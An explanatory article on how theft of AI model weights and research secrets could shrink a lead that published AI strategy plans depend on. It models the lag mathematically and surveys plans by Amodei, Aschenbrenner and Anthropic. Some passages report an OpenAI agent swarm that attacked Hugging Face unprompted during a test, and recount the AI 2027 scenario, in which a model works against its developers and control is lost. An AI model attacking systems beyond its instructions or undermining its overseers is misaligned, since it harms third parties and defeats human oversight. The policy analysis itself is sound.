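# Theft of AI model weights and research secrets as a threat to plans that rely on an AI lead

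## Model weights, research methods and what it means to be ahead

The theft of artificial intelligence (AI) model weights and research secrets is espionage against the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It costs those companies money, as any theft of trade secrets does, but it also threatens some published plans for the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. These plans rely on a responsible company or a group of democracies staying months or years ahead of its rivals and using that time for safety research, bargaining or sharing benefits. A state that copies the leader's model, or learns how the leader built it, can shrink that lead without inventing anything itself.

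American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead in AI today. On an index kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. China is the closest rival. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a commission of the US Congress, lists what China may want to take: model weights, the algorithms and tacit knowledge used in training, and the chips that models run on. A lead in AI consists of much the same things.

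### Weights, and why copying them is cheap

The model behind a system such as ChatGPT or Claude is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a computer puts a user's text through a long series of multiplications with those numbers. Training sets the weights, which start as random values. The computer repeatedly predicts the next piece of some text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve its predictions. The laboratory saves copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Anyone who has the final checkpoint and enough chips can run the model without the training data or the people who built it.

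The leading American companies do not publish the size of their models, but Chinese companies often do. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). In common formats each weight takes one or two bytes, so the file is between 2.8 and 5.6 terabytes and fits on one large hard drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many homes have, the smaller version would take a little over six hours to copy.

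Producing the weights is much harder than copying them. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A large training run takes perhaps three months and is only the last step. Most of the money that laboratories spend on compute (the use of chips for calculation) goes on experiments, as Epoch AI points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The finished weights reflect what the laboratory learned from all those experiments, including the failed ones, and a copy costs the same whether the original cost a thousand dollars or a billion to produce. The gap widens each year, because the price of a hard drive hardly changes while the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of two to three and a half annually, by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate.

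Running a model needs chips too, though far fewer. The test costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), indicate the scale. One attempt at a long simulated attack on a company network used up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At list prices, that came to about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

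Running a model takes a minimum number of chips, because together they must hold the whole model in fast memory at once. A current top-end AI chip has roughly 200 to 300 gigabytes of fast memory, so a model the size of Kimi K3 needs ten to fifteen chips even at one byte per weight. Beyond that minimum, cost rises with use. Running ten thousand copies around the clock takes a data centre, and its owner decides how many copies run.

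### What a lead consists of

Here, "lead" means the number of months a rival would need to match the leader's present capability. It comes from chips, algorithmic insights and the finished model.

An actor's supply of chips limits how large a model it can train, how many experiments it can run beforehand and how many copies it can run afterwards. Chinese companies are short of chips, partly because of American export controls. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

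Algorithmic insights are methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the compute that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain a year from better methods alone. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, while weights sit in one place. Some insights are short enough to pass on in conversation, and someone who holds the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

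A finished model is made using chips, insights and data, and it is the only one of the four that a thief can take whole. Data is a separate input, but in measuring a lead it can be counted as part of the model, which was trained on it.

A lead in chips or methods can be roughly expressed in months. Suppose a rival knows every method the leader knows but always has a tenth of the leader's compute, and both increase their training spending two- to three-and-a-half-fold a year, the rate Woodward and Rogoyski report. Better methods multiply that by nearly three each year, so each side's effective compute grows about six- to tenfold a year. The rival would then reach the leader's present level in 12 to 16 months. This calculation assumes compute grows only as fast as spending, which overstates the wait somewhat because a dollar buys more computing each year. Even so, most published estimates of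 the lag are well under a year. Either rivals are catching up with less compute than the calculation assumes, or the estimates miss part of the lead, and there is evidence for both. Epoch AI's tentative view is that companies with little compute can cut the amount they need several-fold by training on the outputs of stronger models (distillation), though probably not the full tenfold.

DeepSeek-R1 shows that a company can nearly match a rival's finished model and the insight behind it while remaining well behind on chips. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had worked out its own method and released R1, which came close to o1 on some benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took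 ten times as many, though the o1 figure depends on an assumption about which earlier model OpenAI started from. R1 was a real achievement in efficiency, but OpenAI still had far more computing power for building its next models.

### How large the lead is now

Most current estimates compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the comparison also gives a rough measure of how far China is from the frontier. The main sources are Epoch AI, AISI and AISI's US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running index of its work, adds two figures from autumn 2026.

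| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, on an index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open-weight models and earlier closed ones, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models, on nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
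| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, on an index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and US models, on the index of many benchmarks | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

For its May figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the statistical resamplings of the benchmark scores. Requiring the open model's central score to be higher raised the average lag from four months to six. The average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so by this measure the lead has not been shrinking.

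AISI tested only hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On a simulated company network, a chain of 32 steps that might take a human expert 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability had narrowed. But AISI warns against applying the result to other abilities, or concluding from it that open models will match the jump in hacking skill that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October figure is at the long end of AISI's range. Since the tests differ, that is weak evidence that the gap is widening and fairly good evidence that it did not keep narrowing.

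Both governments tested the same DeepSeek model. AISI found V4-Pro about five months behind on its short hacking tasks, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were held out, so developers could not have trained on their questions. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their makers tune them harder for public ones. Lohn's "about half a year" is a reasonable single estimate of the gap, give or take a couple of months, though there is more reason to suspect that it is too low than too high.

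All these figures give the age of the closed model that the rival has just matched, whereas the lead is the time the rival still needs to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal if progress is steady but differ after a sudden jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), shows that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a composite index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. Nobody could know then how long it would take to gain the remaining nine points.

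### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The comparisons also depend on what companies choose to release. A laboratory may hold a model back while it runs safety tests, because the model is dangerous, or because the model is more useful to the company's own researchers. A laboratory's lead depends on when it gains a capability, but outsiders see only the release date.

The error is easy to write down. If the leader sits on its models for d₁ months and the rival for d₂, then

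true lead = measured lag + d₁ − d₂.

If the measured lag is four months, and the leader waits four months to release a model while its rival waits one, the true lead is seven months. These numbers are only an illustration, since laboratories do not publish their delays, but there are reasons to expect the leader's delay, d₁, to be longer than the rival's. Lohn describes the Chinese companies as competing for wide use by giving away models that are good enough, which favours quick release. Moonshot AI, for example, planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model. By contrast, Anthropic had not made Mythos generally available when Lohn testified, and he remarked that China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from 2025, argues that,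 for the same reason, internal models are the real frontier and the more valuable target.

The correction can also reduce the estimated lead. A state programme that never publishes would have a large d₂, so the true lead over it would be smaller than any benchmark shows. No public estimate covers that case.

### A thief without chips, and a rival with good scores

A government that steals the best model in the world but owns very few AI chips can run perhaps a handful of copies. That may be enough for hacking, since a capable attacker is cheap to run at $85 an attempt, but it is very little for speeding up AI research or putting a model to work across an economy. "Capability" in the definition therefore has to mean what an actor can do at the scale its purpose requires, and a single theft can eliminate a lead for one purpose while barely reducing it for another. Chips would be the binding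 limit for most countries, since Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. China is the only plausible thief that could run a stolen model in bulk, though not on the scale of the American companies.

A rival may instead match the leader's scores by honest work, as Kimi K3 seemed to. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026). AISI and CAISI then jointly tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code, while the most capable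 closed models reached it on 20 of the flaws. Those closed models ran with their safeguards switched off, and one benchmark is limited evidence, but the gap is too wide to be noise.

Even if a rival's models matched the leader's on today's tests, the leader could still do research faster, because it has more chips for experiments and can run more copies of its best model on AI research. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gain from those extra copies was noticeable at most, and expected it to grow within a few years. Suppose the two sides are level now and the leader advances one and a half times as fast. After a year, the leader will have made progress that would take the rival 18 months, putting the rival six months behind. That could be enough for a plan that needs a lead a year from now, but not for one that needs it today. A lead measured in months therefore means little unless the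 plan also says when it needs that lead.

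## Plans that need a responsible actor to stay ahead

Several published plans depend on having a lead at a particular time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has developed one in a series of essays since 2024, and Anthropic published a related plan in May 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published another in 2024. The plans differ on who should lead, by how much and to what end, but all of them rest on four claims:

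1. The favoured actor is ahead of its rivals by some margin.
2. The margin lasts as long as the work that needs it.
3. The actor spends the margin as it promised.
4. Rivals cannot take the margin away.

All four have to hold. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. In practice they are linked, because a leader that sees its margin shrinking has more reason to break a promise to go slowly. A single theft can therefore eliminate both the margin and the restraint.

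### Democracies ahead of autocracies

Amodei first set out his plan, which he called an "entente", in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. Amodei did not quantify this advantage, which he said might be only temporary. The coalition would use it to build military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy, until even its adversaries did better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei modelled the offer on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries.

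Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is "fundamentally flawed" and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control AI that outperforms people at everything, so even the winner of a race to build it would lose. On this view, a lead is useful only if the safety work can be finished before the lead runs out. Amodei's later essays come much closer to this worry than his 2024 essay did.

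Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) keeps the coalition and the chip controls. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies. He gives three main reasons why autocracies must not build it first. AI could replace the human enforcers rulers now need, who sometimes refuse orders. Countries without comparable AI would have no defence against AI-directed drones or hacking. And since each generation of AI helps to build the next, whoever is ahead may pull further away. He does not trust nuclear weapons to keep the balance, because AI might find a way to locate submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. A coalition with "predominance" in powerful AI, he writes, could defend itself against autocracies, contain them and limit their abuses.

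Amodei's January list of five defences against autocracy omits the offer to share benefits, which was half of the 2024 plan. He says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. These limits affect whether the leader would use its lead as promised, which some readers doubt. A critic in the American magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objects to his handing such power to the American military under its present leadership.

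Among these plans, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) gives the clearest figure for the size of the lead. In the first of its two scenarios, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and curbed distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the gap still growing. Anthropic expects three main gains from such a lead: time for democracies to set the rules for AI, a deterrent to aggression, and leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

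In the other future, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies have kept up by smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad and distilling American models. China also puts AI to work in its economy and armed forces faster than its rivals, which makes up for its slightly weaker models. So Anthropic's plan requires a lead in model capability, but that lead is not enough on its own. The company considers capability the most important of four fronts. The others are adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability while the economy changes.

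A lead of 12 to 24 months is two to four times the present gap of roughly half a year. Anthropic does not show how it arrived at the figure, but the growth rates from the previous section allow a rough check. The company cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A rival that knew every American method but had an eleventh of the compute would trail by about 12 to 17 months. Chips alone could therefore produce the lower part of the range, if the controls worked and the rival could not make up its shortage by distillation. A lead of 24 months would also require the Americans to know methods that the Chinese did not. Anthropic expects more chips to lead to better methods, because a laboratory that has them can run more experiments and discover more. The plan would then depend on keeping those methods secret, but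 the paper's three recommendations concern chips, distillation and exports.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a post in Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI, criticizes the tone of Anthropic's paper as dogmatic, meaning confident in opinions without a basis in fact. The criticism fits less well where the paper discusses the compute gap, because Anthropic gives evidence for it, including a forecast that Huawei will make 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic offers much less evidence for what the lead would achieve.

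In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. Anthropic's answer is that a government can field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". That is believable for hacking, which the model can mostly do itself, but harder to believe for drone swarms, which have to be manufactured first. The military value of a 12-month lead therefore depends heavily on how much of the advantage is software.

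### Time for safety work

A lead can also give developers time to make AI safe. Opponents of US AI laws often say that China will jump ahead if America slows down. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that this argument is "absolutely correct". He concluded that democracies must be ahead of China, partly because a close race leaves nobody free to be careful. Anthropic similarly argues that companies would feel pressure to release models without proper tests if Chinese rivals were close behind.

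These plans assume that the favoured actor is the more careful one. Anthropic's evidence is that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, against 8% for American models. The comparison favours the Americans but does not show that they are careful enough. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to. Amodei has acknowledged similar though less severe incidents at Anthropic.

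In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gave the best-known estimate of how large a lead is needed. He considers an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. He thinks a lead of one to two years would leave "a reasonable margin to get safety right" and to get through the unstable period around the explosion. With a lead of one to two months, he expects a breakneck arms race with "no room at all" for safety. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he adds that every month of lead matters. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, provided they kept their methods secret. The present gap of about half a year lies between his two cases.

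*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a lead that Aschenbrenner considers hopelessly small. A Chinese company is only about two months behind the leading American company, OpenBrain, partly because China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain then finds signs that its newest model is working against it. In one ending, OpenBrain presses on and humanity loses control. In the slowdown ending, it takes the model out of use, goes back to an older one and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. The US government makes up for the lost time by bringing other American companies' computing power under OpenBrain's control, and the United States and China reach an agreement in 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not offer this ending as a recommendation, but it shows that for a two-month lead to be enough, the leader would need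 a reserve of chips large enough to win back the months spent on safety.

Amodei combined the two purposes in January. He proposed denying chips to the autocracies to slow them "for a few years", which would give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully while still comfortably winning. At that point he considered it untenable to slow the technology down substantially. By September he had changed his mind about the leaders' own pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that progress had sped up drastically since the summer, because AI was increasingly building its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown bought "even an extra year or two"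 before models reached critical levels of capability.

An extra year or two is a long time compared with the present lead. Suppose that a rival would reach the critical level L months after the leader if neither slowed down. Chip controls delay the rival by a further D months, and the leader takes E extra months for safety work. When the leader reaches the critical level, its remaining lead is

L + D − E.

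If the leader is six months ahead and nothing delays the rival, an extra year of safety work puts the leader six months behind, and two extra years put it 18 months behind. Even the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's better future would only just cover the extra time that Amodei wants, leaving nothing for bargaining or deterrence. This arithmetic slightly overstates the leader's loss, because a rival that gets part of its speed from copying the leader will slow down when the leader does. But a leader that plans to take a full year and still finish six months ahead needs a total of about 18 months from its existing lead and the rival's delay.

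This is why Amodei does not rely on the lead alone. In his plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company and check its safety practices. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. If China slowed down as much as the United States, D would equal E and the lead would not shrink. The two countries could then gain the time even without a lead.

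*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that an Anthropic co-founder describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express reports his view that, in the meantime, any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake. He backs tighter chip controls, stronger protection against theft and measures against distillation.

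The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The article draws on a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth case, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the other player races to catch up.

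The article places Amodei's proposal in the Subversion case. In the model, that case ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when the supply of chips shrinks. This is a stronger objection to using chip controls to persuade China to stop than to using them to make the sprint too slow to matter, as Amodei does. But the laggard's fear matters to his plan too, and by the article's count he gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

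In November, Amodei maintained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers must slow down. He proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors by themselves.

The time a leader gains makes only its own system safer. A rival that arrives a year later with a careless system brings the danger back, unless the leader has published its safety methods and the rival has adopted them. So a plan to use a lead for safety work also needs a way to handle the rival. Aschenbrenner's answer is a deal, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, while Amodei's in January was containment.

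### Leading in order to share

In a democratic-lead plan, the leading democracies use their advantage to set terms, and the plan can work without rivals' agreement. In a lead-then-share plan, the leader offers rivals benefits or access in return for accepting limits, so the plan fails if they refuse. The 2024 entente had elements of both, since the coalition would build military superiority regardless and share the benefits with anyone who accepted its terms.

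Aschenbrenner's plan has a similar second stage. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and a nonproliferation regime. Aschenbrenner wants the offer to come from a position of strength because Beijing would know only then that it could not win.

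Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, proposed one version, *Chips for Peace*, in 2024. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also work together to prevent non-members from undercutting them, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. Their leverage would come mainly from the supply of chips, which the United States and its allies control. Copying a model doesn't give a thief any chips, so this leverage would survive a theft that ended a lead in models.

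Beyond the four claims, both proposals require that rivals prefer the offer to whatever they could get by catching up, and that they believe the leader will still share after it has won. The legal scholar Peter Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), argues that China will not agree to slow down on terms that keep it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of the lead and thinks the prospects for working with China on safety are best when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities.

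The two views disagree about what a large lead does to the weaker side. A large lead gives China more reason to want a deal, since it would otherwise lose. It also makes China more suspicious of any terms that would keep the gap in place. A lead would probably help most if the offer let the weaker side catch up under supervision, but the leader would then be agreeing to give up the advantage that made its rival willing to negotiate. A rival that has already stolen the model has less reason to make concessions for access to it.

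The leader can share a model and still keep most of its lead by letting other countries use it through the leader's own data centres, since it can withdraw the service if they break the agreement. If it hands over the weights, it cannot take them back, so it loses its lead in models and keeps only its advantage in chips and methods.

### One company at the frontier

Anthropic also has its own reasons to stay near the front, and they concern other AI companies more than China. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, concludes that the risks from its models are low and that continued development passes "a societal cost-benefit test". It says continued development keeps the company able to choose especially beneficial uses for AI, make safer practices practical, and inform the world about the technology. All three depend on building models that matter to the industry, which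 does not require a lead of any particular number of months.

Amodei calls the way this influence spreads a "Race to the Top". In *Part 2*, he writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, those companies usually take much more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have the same effect. This works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for one that is behind. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, which is a drawback for a company that wants more time for safety.

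By the definition used here, this plan hardly depends on a lead, because a company's influence fades gradually as it falls behind. Foreign theft would also harm this purpose least. If a Chinese agency copied a model from Anthropic, job candidates in California would still have the same employers to choose from. The theory has other weak points. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

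### How large a margin, and for how long

Only two of the plans specify their target lead in months or years.

| Plan | Who leads | Margin | How long | What the lead buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | A coalition of democracies | No number | Perhaps only for a time | Military superiority, and terms for sharing benefits |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | The United States and its allies | 1 to 2 years | Through the intelligence explosion and its aftermath | Safety work, military advantage, then a deal |
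| *Chips for Peace*, 2024 | The United States and its allies | No number | Open | Common rules in return for benefits |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, 2025 | One American company | About 2 months, plus pooled chips | Until the 2028 agreement | A controllable AI, then a deal |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Democracies | No number | "A few years" of chip controls | Careful development, and containment of autocracies |
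| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic | A place at the frontier | Open | Influence on other companies and the public |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Democracies | 12 to 24 months | In 2028 and beyond | Rules, leverage and deterrence |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The United States | An extra year or two of safety work | Until models reach critical capability | Alignment and testing |

Aschenbrenner's lead of one to two years matches Anthropic's 12 to 24 months, but Aschenbrenner treats it largely as time to spend on safety, while Anthropic treats it as an advantage for democracies to keep.

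A lead meant to give time for safety work has to last as long as that work takes, and nobody knows how long that is. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both give a figure of a year or two, but neither derives it from a list of tasks. The lead also has to come shortly before the leader's models become dangerous.

A lead helps in bargaining only if the rival can see it. Being months ahead with models that outsiders have never tested does not make Beijing more willing to sign an agreement. The lead also has to last through the negotiations and until each side can check that the other is complying, which could take years. Whether the rival expects the lead to last matters more than its exact size, because a rival that expects to catch up in a year can wait instead of signing.

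The lead needed for dominance is the hardest to estimate. Aschenbrenner thinks that even a lead of months on superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage, because so much would happen in each month. If Amodei is right that a leader in self-improving AI may pull further away, a small initial lead could also become permanent. But if the leader first needs factories and armies to turn its AI lead into dominance, the lead must last for years, as Bauschard's questions suggest. Nobody has tested either view. A government that gained such a lead would need to keep it indefinitely, since a rival that caught up would have strong reason to end that dominance.

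Each month a leader spends on safety work that its rival does not match leaves one less month for bargaining or for gaining a military advantage. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. China might act before the advantage was complete, by sabotaging data centres or stealing the model, so a country that openly seeks dominance may have less time to achieve it than its lead suggests.

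## How stealing a model shortens a lead

A rival that steals the leader's weights no longer has to train its own equivalent. Its lag behind the leader shrinks to the age of the stolen checkpoint plus the time it takes to get the model running on its own chips. From then on, the lead depends on how fast each side advances. The likelihood of a theft depends on the laboratories' security, but one can work out the effect of a theft separately.

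### A formula for the lead after a theft

Let d be the rival's delay just after the theft, in months, and suppose the rival then advances at a fraction g of the leader's speed. With g = 0.6, the rival makes as much progress in ten months as the leader makes in six. After t months,

lead = d + (1 − g)t.

The formula is an illustration, since nobody has measured g for a rival with a stolen model. If d is 1 and g is 0.6, the leader adds 0.4 months to its lead every month. A plan that needs a six-month lead then cannot start for 12.5 months, or longer if the rival steals again. If the rival steals a fresh checkpoint every six months, the lead never exceeds 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 months, and the plan can never start. The result depends heavily on g, as these figures for d = 1 show.

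| Rival's speed as a fraction of the leader's (g) | Wait for a six-month lead | Largest lead if the rival steals every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 months | 5.8 months |
| 0.4 | 8 months | 4.6 months |
| 0.6 | 12.5 months | 3.4 months |
| 0.8 | 25 months | 2.2 months |
| 1 | Never | 1 month |

The formula counts the lead in months of the leader's progress, as AISI and Epoch AI do when they measure how far open-weight models trail. A slower rival needs longer than that to make the same progress. If the leader stopped after 12.5 months to do safety work, a rival at g = 0.6 would take ten months to catch up. A plan that needs the lead only for a six-month pause could therefore start the pause after six and a half months.

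The lag that Epoch AI measures between open-weight and closed models gives some indirect evidence about g. It has hardly changed since 2023, which means the followers advanced almost as fast as the leaders, so g was close to 1. If a rival kept up that pace after a theft, the lead would hardly grow back. But it would probably slow down, because followers can copy published methods and train on the leaders' outputs, and a rival only a month behind has less to copy than one six months behind. The lead would then grow back towards its usual half-year or so. A plan that needs 12 to 24 months would still need some other source of lead.

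A stolen model can also raise g, because laboratories increasingly use their best models to do AI research. Suppose the rival would advance at a fraction c of the leader's speed if both had equally good AI assistance. Then

g = c × (rival's research speed-up ÷ leader's research speed-up).

Suppose c is 0.6, the leader's best model triples the pace of its research, and the rival's own model raises its pace by half. Before the theft, g is 0.6 × 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.3, and the leader gains 0.7 months of lead every month. Once the rival runs the stolen model, g is 0.6 and the leader gains only 0.4 months. So the theft shortens the lead immediately and also slows its recovery. The calculation overstates this slowdown because it treats all progress as coming from research. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute only about half of AI progress to better methods and the rest to more compute. The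 slowdown also fades when the leader trains a better model, unless the rival steals that one too or uses the first stolen model to build its own successor.

### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* tells a story that includes such a theft and gives numbers for it. The numbers are guesses, though informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026.

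In the scenario AI 2027, the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence officers think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They could take Agent-1, which speeds up research by about 50%, or wait for a better model and risk being locked out. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

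In the AI 2027 scenario, the thieves take one version of Agent-2's weights, a file of about three terabytes. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy immediately starts to fall behind. Spies have been passing on OpenBrain's research methods for years, which helps DeepCent understand the stolen model.

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power. Its chips are worse on average and of several kinds, which makes them harder to link together, and its training code is more complicated and fails more often. According to a footnote, working around these problems is a good first use of the stolen model, Agent-2, which within about a month helps DeepCent use its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. DeepCent then trains the model further. By August it is two months behind but still moving at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has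 fewer chips. Its AI systems make research ten times faster, compared with 25 times for OpenBrain's.

The formula doesn't reproduce this result. With d = 1 and g = 0.5, the lead after six months should be four months. It is only two because OpenBrain is speeding up. Between March and August 2027 its research speed-up rises from 4 to 25, which means that it doubles about every two months. When progress doubles at a steady rate, half of everything achieved so far comes from the latest doubling. A rival that has always moved at half the leader's speed has achieved half as much, so it stands where the leader stood one doubling ago, or two months. More generally, if the leader's speed doubles every T months, the lead settles near

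T × log₂(1/g).

The lead eventually settles at a value that does not depend on the starting delay d. As progress accelerates, the head start from a theft matters less and less, but the stolen model's help with the thief's research continues to matter. If weaker models had held DeepCent to a quarter of OpenBrain's pace, the lead would have settled near four months instead of two.

An intelligence explosion creates a problem for plans that state their margin in calendar months, because the leader may be unable to build up a lead of a year, however far ahead its models are. At 10 to 25 times the normal pace, two months bring 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress on methods. Safety work could speed up too, if researchers could hand much of it to AI systems they trusted. In the AI 2027 scenario they can't, because OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against them.

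The theft also leaves the Americans with fewer options. The President retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, estimates that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to move from stopping criminal gangs to stopping the best-resourced state operations. So the leader cannot rule out a second theft for most of 2027. By August, officials have drafted plans to transfer other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain and to bomb data centres in China. China now has an interest in an arms control treaty, but American diplomats do not pursue its offers to talk.

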